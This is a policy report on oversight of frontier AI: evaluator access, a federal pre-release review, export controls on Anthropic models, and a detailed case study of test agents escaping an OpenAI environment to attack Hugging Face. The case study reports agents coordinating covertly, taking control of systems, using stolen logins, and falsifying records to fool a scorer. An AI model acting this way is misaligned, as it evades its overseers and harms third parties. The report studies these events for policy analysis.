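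Anthropic has a standard of independence for its evaluators, which includes owning no equity in the company. Friendships are harder to regulate, especially in a small field where most qualified people know one another. METR called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate in a published review, which is some evidence that its ties have not stopped it from criticising the company. The danger may be greater in judgements the public never sees, such as whether to press for one more document or to accept a redaction.

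Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential, METR also has the right to publish. The authority behind bank examiners can act without publicity, but METR depends on publicity because nobody has to obey it. Anthropic's redactions are therefore more damaging to METR than redactions would be to a bank examiner, whose superiors can read the full text.

### The case for keeping access voluntary

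Companies have good reasons to be more open with an invited partner than with an official who might penalise them. A company that feared a fine might hand over only what the law required, and only after its lawyers had reviewed the material. CAISI has tested unreleased models with their safeguards removed, whereas SB 53 gives California no express right to test a model. NIST also wrote the new agreements to be flexible so they could keep up with changes in AI, and a testing law would take longer to amend.

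The methods are immature too. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out at a conference in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. She also warned that testing a model alone may miss what it can do with better surrounding software. Both problems support Dean Ball's point that policymakers would struggle to define the best standards.

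These are weaker arguments for letting a company decide whether anyone tests its model at all. An evaluator who expects to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, and a company that dislikes the findings can offer less access next time. Transluce has limited this problem by securing the right to publish which requests OpenAI declined. Disclosing refusals makes it embarrassing to shut out an evaluator, but an executive might accept that to keep a launch date.

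Anthropic also planned to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding, access and guarantees of independence. A law could support evaluators without prescribing any tests, by requiring companies to admit qualified evaluators, forbidding companies to end their access during a dispute, and giving a public authority the unredacted report.

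## Federal review before release, and how close it comes to licensing

The US federal government has come closer than any other authority to deciding when a company may release a frontier model. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary review of the models most capable of hacking. The order expressly ruled out licensing. By the end of the month, his administration had made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of a third.

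### What the order offers

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its new model Mythos had advanced hacking abilities. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Agencies had 60 days to design these tests and a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

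1. ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the early access to improve cybersecurity

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer only three days. The order sets no passing standard for the tests and doesn't specify what happens if the government finds something alarming.

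Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that section authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. A June 2026 essay in Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports that the White House had also said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

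This denial covers only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves all the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also gives companies no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer whose review took too long could not rely on the order in court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several possible gaps in the voluntary review: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. Because the review focuses on hacking, it also offers little to safety staff who fear that a model could help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

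### Three days after launch

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. The US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release.

The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

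On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

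Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. But his letter gave no details of what had gone wrong. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

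Anthropic later tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the government withdrew a model over something people could already do with competitors' products.

The legal basis was new as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked this power. An Anthropic customer with employees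 in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

The decision involved few people. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government broader early access to its models and safeguards, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks,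 and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

### OpenAI waits for a green light

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it.

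OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps good tools from the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI assessed the model as below the Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws but did not turn them into a complete attack on its own.

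On 7 July, the administration gave what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called a "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, after a 13-day limited preview. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

No law appears to have required OpenAI to wait. But the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, and OpenAI could reasonably expect similar treatment if it refused.

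### A licence without the rules of one

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this is a licensing system in practice. He writes that no single step created a licence, but together the steps let the president decide what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, which makes the review "voluntary" in name only.

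This is hard to check because the administration, which says it completed the framework on 1 August, has not published the text, the list of participating companies or the legal authority behind it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued four federal offices for this information on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In November, The Information reported that the government was still withholding it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

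Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large AI companies have read the framework but most open-source developers have not. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October), Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose its early access to American models.

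The federal measures have few of the features that make ordinary licensing decisions, such as approval of a new medicine, predictable and open to challenge.

| Feature of a licence | Voluntary framework | Export controls on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No; the tests are classified and the framework is secret | No stated standard for adequate safeguards |
| Duty to apply | None on paper | Yes, but for one company and only for access by foreign nationals |
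| Reasons for a decision | No published duty to give any | A general fear of foreign military use, without details |
| Appeal | The order creates no enforceable rights | A lawsuit after the models were already offline |
| Public record | None | Letters that journalists obtained |

Conner's description fits GPT-5.6 well, because only selected partners had the model until officials agreed to a wider release. Having to wait for that agreement is the most important practical effect of a licence, but companies may not always need it. Altman described the later review of GPT-6 Astra as voluntary, and without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell what would have happened if the government had objected.

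Proper licensing also limits the authority that grants the licence. The medicines regulator has to apply the same criteria to every company, and a company that is refused can ask why. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision the "worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came only after release. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and now had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approvals.

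The Commerce Department could fix part of this without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests it publish the technical characteristics that would bring a model under export controls, so developers know in advance what worries the government. An essay in the Harvard Law Review is more doubtful about using export law this way. In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule containing the category that would have covered model weights.

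### Whose objections the power serves

The Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic released the models, much faster than California or the European Commission has acted against any developer. That speed gives safety staff some leverage, because an engineer who thinks a model's safeguards against hacking are too weak can now warn management that the government might withdraw the product. SB 53 also protects risk evaluators who report a catastrophic risk to a federal authority, and Commerce has shown it can act on a report.

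But the government wanted to keep a powerful tool away from foreign intelligence services, not to support Anthropic's safety staff against their management. There is no public sign that the staff had opposed the release, and the company had doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch. A safety team may also have quite different worries from the government's. The licence requirement did not apply to Americans, although an American criminal could misuse the model just as easily, and it did not stop Anthropic from using the models internally.

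The order may have hindered safety work. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees, presumably including any who studied the models' dangers, could not lawfully use either model without a licence. Foreign evaluators such as UK AISI would have needed one too.

Government decisions do not necessarily follow a company's own risk ratings. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI rated below Critical, stayed in limited preview for 13 days at the government's request. OpenAI released Astra, which it rated Critical, two days after announcing that its safeguards were sufficient. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as better safeguards or an earlier review, but the public has not seen them.

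The government could also stop a model for political reasons. The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the military's use of its models, and Transformer said it was hard to tell whether the June decision was about safety or about crushing a company the government disliked. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but he worries that a president with this power could delay one company's model while approving a competitor's, or secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics.

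The power could also make companies less candid. Amazon's researchers found a weakness, and within days the model was offline worldwide. If a safety team finds a similar weakness in its own company's model, the company's lawyers may now tell the team to be careful what it writes down.

### The case for a statutory power

In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat argued that the June order lays the groundwork for a workable system but fails to make it mandatory. She summarised the argument for the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The order rules out an "FDA for AI", named after the American medicines regulator, but it also creates a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A licensing regulator would need such a benchmark to decide which models to examine.

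Anthropic, the company hit by the export controls, also wants the government to have power over releases. On the day it received the directive, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the models returned, it asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such rules, because they would bind its competitors and protect it from another surprise directive. But it was also offering to accept a power that had just cost it nearly three weeks of sales of its newest models.

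Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose its use of the power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. He sees two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the problem.

Conner's proposal would leave release as the default, and Anthropic's could too. A licensing regulator would give an overruled safety team stronger support, because management would need the team's help to produce the evidence for approval.

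### The case against a licence

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objected mainly that a "regulatory choke point" designed with the best intentions will inevitably become "a tool of political power" for a later administration. It made this argument in May 2026, a month before the export controls. It preferred a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, under which companies would agree to give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. The government would then have time to identify threats and respond through existing channels, without a new law.

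Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute also favours industry standards. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he welcomed the accord between the White House and leading AI companies as a step towards self-regulation, though he thought it left questions unanswered.

Licensing also faces a constitutional objection, because American courts are very suspicious of laws that require the government's permission to publish something. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, concludes that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections whether or not they do. Such protections could make a licence fairer, but they might also make it harder for the government to refuse one when the evidence is uncertain, which is when a safety team would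 most need a refusal.

The events of June support the James Madison Institute's fear of political power but weaken its conclusion. The administration found a way to control releases through export law without a licensing statute, and it could do so without publishing criteria or giving detailed reasons. Rejecting a statute therefore doesn't keep politics out of releases. A statute would still add a risk, because it would give every future administration secure legal power over every frontier model, whereas under the present arrangement a court may yet find that the Commerce Department exceeded its authority.

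Ball and Frazier's alternative would work well with a company that wants to cooperate. It would help much less if management had already decided to overrule its safety staff, because management would also decide whether to share the model and whether to wait for the results. A licensing requirement would take that choice away, but the authority might still hear only management's side. Congress could prevent this by requiring every application to include the safety team's recommendation and any objections to the release.

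## A worked case: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that uses a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype OpenAI never intended to release, so outsiders who review models before release had no reason to examine it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's safety staff had asked management to stop the tests. The case therefore mostly shows how outside backstops perform when a company's own safety function fails to recognise a danger.

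### From the first signs to disclosure

OpenAI published its fullest account of the attack, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August. The agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on a sealed environment to contain them. The agents could install software only through a shared internal store, which they used to exchange messages and to escape the environment.

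| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | An agent with a task it could not complete offline tried to reach the internet through the store. Others began leaving notes there for one another. | OpenAI's account mentions no response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet. Some used exposed login tokens to set up relays on Hugging Face. | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and unauthorised internet access |
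| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic put the store out of action | Responders discovered the takeover and took the store offline |
| 6–7 July | | OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and resumed its hacking tests |
| 8–10 July | Agents found another way online, set up a new message board and shared 14 working Hugging Face logins | OpenAI did not notice |
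| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and copied private code and data | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| 19 July | Agents took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
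| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a separate inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day as OpenAI's report. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July, of which about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research.

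Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua. Agents with this ability could have done far more damage to a hospital or a bank.

### Two decisions to carry on

By 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but they let the test continue. On 5 July, responders found something worse. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The company fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its hacking tests two days later, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

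Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some of the signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

The people who saw the first alert chose not to stop the test, and what they knew did not reach the leaders who might have chosen differently. Management therefore doesn't seem to have overruled its safety staff. The test also continued by default, much as a release goes ahead unless someone intervenes.

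OpenAI has since promised to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause an activity or let it resume. It is also building a system that ends a test automatically if the staff on call do not answer an alert quickly. These changes are sensible and suggest that the rules in June were unclear. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it rests on the company's own reconstruction of events.

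### The safety committee in the background

OpenAI's public account mentions the SSC only in connection with the response to the attack. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) promised to brief the committee regularly on new security controls, which were slowing down its research. An early version of the post also gave the committee oversight of the company's review. The technical report later said that the investigation and fixes had been subject to review through OpenAI's safety governance, which includes the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee demanded or rejected anything.

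The SSC had a chance to step in before the attack, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. OpenAI's responders had found the takeover of the software store four days earlier. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a version of GPT-5.6 with reduced safeguards. If the SSC's members had known about the takeover, they could have delayed the release until they learned what GPT-5.6 had been doing in the tests, but it isn't public whether they knew.

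Delaying GPT-5.6 would not have stopped the research prototype. Only a small number of staff used it, and the SSC would have had to read its powers broadly to end an internal test. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, two weeks after the agents first broke into Hugging Face. No outside authority is known to have ordered this.

### Below the reporting threshold in California

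*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California held that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. According to KQED, the law did not apply because the attack had not killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The first reason is convincing for most parts of the statutory definition. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the damage came close to $1 billion.

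The second is more debatable. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym tests hacking. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their own actions, and had succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated.

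OpenAI could answer that these falsifications were all small and that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. It could also deny that the falsifications made a catastrophe materially more likely. These are reasonable arguments, but under SB 53 the developer judges them first. If the law had required a report, it would have been due on 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. The evidence of falsified records became public three weeks after that deadline.

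Mission Local reported that SB 53, which did not cover the attack, also did not cover incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The law also did not cover a May incident, uncovered by Reuters months later, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. KQED concluded that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often companies have lost control of a model in development and kept quiet about it.

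### Would the vetoed bill have helped?

Scott Wiener now argues that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, according to Pho.

SB 1047's 72-hour deadline would have made little difference to reporting of the attack itself. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 23 July, but the company went public on 21 July. The rule could have mattered more for the earlier incidents. If the takeover that responders found on 5 July had counted as a safety incident, the state would have heard about it by 8 July, three days before the breach. To prevent the breach, an official would have had to understand the report, take it seriously and persuade OpenAI to stop testing within those three days. A report on the unauthorised internet access in May would have given the state much more time.

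The bill's shutdown requirement would probably have added little, because OpenAI began stopping the tests less than six hours after the alert on 19 July. The problem was that for weeks nobody with the authority to stop them understood what was happening. The yearly independent audit might have helped if the auditor had checked how alerts reached senior staff. Wiener's claim is therefore plausible, but it depends more on audits and early reports than on the bill's better-known restrictions on dangerous releases.

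### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Its proposal would require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and protect against cyber risks throughout development.

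OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face clearly fits. The takeover of OpenAI's software store probably does not, because OpenAI is not a third party. For the same reason, the definition probably does not cover the events of 19 July, when agents read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of passwords and keys. Under this definition, California might still have heard nothing until the agents attacked another company.

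A broader definition would also have drawbacks. Agents often probe the limits of their test environments, and a law that required a report every time could produce more reports than a small state office can handle. A better rule might require a report whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission or gains administrator control of a system, whoever owns it. OpenAI's staff had noticed both kinds of event by 5 July.

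The request came ten days before California's legislative session ended. By early December, no amendment based on it appeared to have become law.

### Washington and Brussels

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. What the FBI did with the report isn't public.

Other federal officials had been looking closely at GPT-5.6, one of the two models involved. On 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, the Trump administration agreed to the model's public release. Neither side has disclosed whether OpenAI had told the officials about the takeover it had found two days earlier. If it had, they might have wanted an explanation first.

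The administration's response also looks lenient compared with the order that forced Anthropic's models offline in June. GPT-5.6 stayed on the market after OpenAI disclosed that a test version had helped attack a real company. One could reasonably argue for leaving it available because the public version had safeguards that the test version lacked, but Anthropic's Fable also had strong safeguards.

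An outside evaluation by UK AISI, which OpenAI cited in its disclosure, had already found that models such as GPT-5.6 were increasingly able to carry out long, multi-step attacks. The evaluation measured the models' capabilities but did not establish whether OpenAI's test environment could contain them.

In Europe, the code of practice gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. If that rule applied, OpenAI had to send the AI Office a first report by about 25 July. It may not have applied, because the AI Act covers models on the EU market and the prototype was never for sale. The GPT-5.6 agents are a harder case because they ran on a test version of a commercial model. The AI Office could not yet enforce its rules either way, and it formally asked OpenAI for information only later.

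### Six days with the transcripts

Much of what the public knows about the agents' motives comes from the access OpenAI gave Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. The three, who took no payment, spent a total of six days at the company's offices and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues' main finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to convince the automated scorer that they had solved their test's tasks properly. The agents hoped that Hugging Face's data would reveal how the scorer worked, though the scorer did not check what they thought it checked. OpenAI had announced in July that the agents were trying to obtain the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board.

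The correction matters for safety because agents that tamper with records to fool a scorer may also mislead the people and monitors who rely on those records. If the agents had only tried to get the answers, OpenAI could have protected itself mainly by hiding them better.

The investigators also found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

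The inquiry was much narrower than a full investigation. It focused on the week of 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published and did not check its claims.

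OpenAI's report does not explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the report contained little reflection on decision-making and safety culture. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI had also left out the instructions it gave the agents. These omissions matter because technical details about the attack cannot show whether the safety function worked.

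METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Neither SB 53 nor any other Californian law described so far would require OpenAI to give investigators this access.

### Letters and subpoenas from the states

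On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 colleagues from other states sent Sam Altman the first coordinated demand from state officials (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California and Delaware, which have their own agreements with OpenAI, did not sign.

The officials told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and warned that it could face court sanctions if it did not. One category covers any concerns, complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for model tests, including more human monitoring. These records could show whether any staff had warned management, the most important open question about the safety function in this case.

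They also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct. Most of the state whistleblower law discussed earlier is Californian. Pressure from 15 other states might therefore make a company more careful, but a letter doesn't give a dismissed employee a new right to sue.

The boldest demand was that OpenAI stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it showed it could run them safely. This came closer to an order to halt than anything else a public authority is known to have done after the attack, but it was only a demand because no court had approved it.

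OpenAI had already blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. It evidently did not stop all advanced hacking tests for long, since it had confirmed its Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra by 1 September. A complete stop would have deprived safety staff of the tests they need to find out how dangerous a model is. The officials' condition that OpenAI first prove it could contain the models was therefore more useful than a permanent ban.

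Alabama went further on its own when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena and an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 21 August 2026).

California announced its formal investigation in September. On 30 September, it served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The investigation did not depend on the attack meeting SB 53's reporting threshold.

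### California's suit

Bonta sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena and about four months after the attack. His suit relied on two broad laws. The unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares.

The California Attorney General says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He accuses the company of assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen while it ignored or missed signs of escape. These are allegations, and by early December no court appeared to have ruled on them, though some of the underlying facts are undisputed.

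| Allegation | What OpenAI has acknowledged or replied |
|---|---|
| It ignored or missed warning signs | Some early signals could have led to an earlier response |
| Its monitoring was inadequate | Its systems did not catch the attack as it happened, and it has since expanded monitoring |
| It misled the public about its safety practices | It points to its efforts to be transparent since the attack |
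| Its culture puts growth ahead of safety | The suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified |
| It obstructed the state's investigation | It has engaged constructively with Bonta's office |

OpenAI also said in a statement that it had published a technical report, commissioned a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). These steps count in OpenAI's favour, but nearly all of them came after the attack, and they do not address the charge that its earlier promises were misleading.

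That charge may be the hardest to prove. Bonta would presumably need to compare particular public statements with what OpenAI knew when it made them. The records from May and June could be decisive, because by then staff had seen agents go online without permission. His other main theory, public nuisance, is unusual for a case about software tests. OpenAI could argue that it harmed a few organisations and not the public at large, while Bonta argues that its testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

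The complaint's introduction mentions neither SB 53 nor the restructuring agreements. Bonta could still use SB 53, because a violation of another law can support a claim of unlawful business practices, but he would have to prove that OpenAI broke a framework it wrote itself. By relying instead on misleading statements and public danger, he can challenge the company's conduct even if its framework allowed it.

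The suit also differs from the restructuring agreements because it concerns tests of models that OpenAI was not releasing, which the agreements do not clearly cover. If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it runs those tests and punish the company if it disobeyed. Such an order would support safety staff far better than a promise in a company policy. But a contested case could take years, and OpenAI will have trained many more models by then.

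### What 17,000 violations would cost

At $2,500 per violation, the total penalty depends on how the judge counts. Hugging Face's interim report, cited in the letter from the 15 attorneys general, attributed more than 17,000 separate actions to OpenAI's agents. If the judge counted each of 17,000 actions as a violation, one defendant would owe:

17,000 × $2,500 = $42.5 million

The total would be $85 million if the nonprofit and the PBC each had to pay the full amount. OpenAI takes in that much in roughly 15 hours at its current revenue.

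A judge might well count fewer violations, because the law punishes business practices, and one decision to run an unsafe test can set off thousands of agent actions. Counting the 700 agents in the attack would give $1.75 million per defendant, and counting 80 losses of control would give $200,000. The judge could also count misleading statements, or the people who relied on them, which might make the total much larger. Even the $42.5 million figure would probably worry OpenAI less than an order to suspend its most valuable research until it could prove that its test environment was secure.

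## How the backstops can be weakened or removed

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack could take years, and some of the backstops described so far may be weaker by the time it ends. Congress could override the state laws, OpenAI's nonprofit could give up the shares that let it control the company, and the evaluators' agreements can expire. A public authority can also keep its powers but lack the staff to use them.

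### Preemption of the state laws

The US Constitution puts valid federal law above state law, so Congress can pass a statute that expressly overrides, or preempts, SB 53. Courts can also find that a state law is preempted because it conflicts with a federal law or because Congress meant to regulate a whole field alone. Each kind of preemption requires a federal law, and an executive order is not enough.

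Congress made the first attempt to block state AI laws. In 2025, a House committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing them to a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By November, Republicans were looking for another way to block enforcement, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In a letter, 36 state attorneys general protested a proposal to use the annual defence bill, and the proposal did not become law.

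President Trump then acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department on 11 December 2025 to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The task force can argue that federal law preempts a state's law, or rely on the Commerce Clause, which limits how far states may burden interstate trade (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of onerous laws by 11 March 2026, but the order itself named only Colorado's (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

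Colorado's law dealt with discrimination by software used in hiring, lending and similar decisions. xAI sued to overturn it on 9 April, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the case about two weeks later. All the parties then asked the judge to suspend the deadlines because legislators might rewrite the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. On 14 May, the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled on the federal government's arguments, though the suit may not have caused the change.

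xAI has done worse in Minnesota, where it sued in July over a ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures. The Justice Department supported the company, as Constantin reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). On 4 September, the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The company has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Neither case concerned frontier safety or produced a ruling on preemption. But xAI and the Justice Department attacked Colorado's law partly on free-speech grounds, and a developer could try the same argument against SB 53, which forces companies to publish their frameworks.

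Two federal agencies have looked for their own authority to preempt state AI laws. In 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked whether these laws obstruct telecommunications services. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied that the FCC has no authority over information services such as AI (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a statement that federal law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answered that the FTC cannot preempt state law either.

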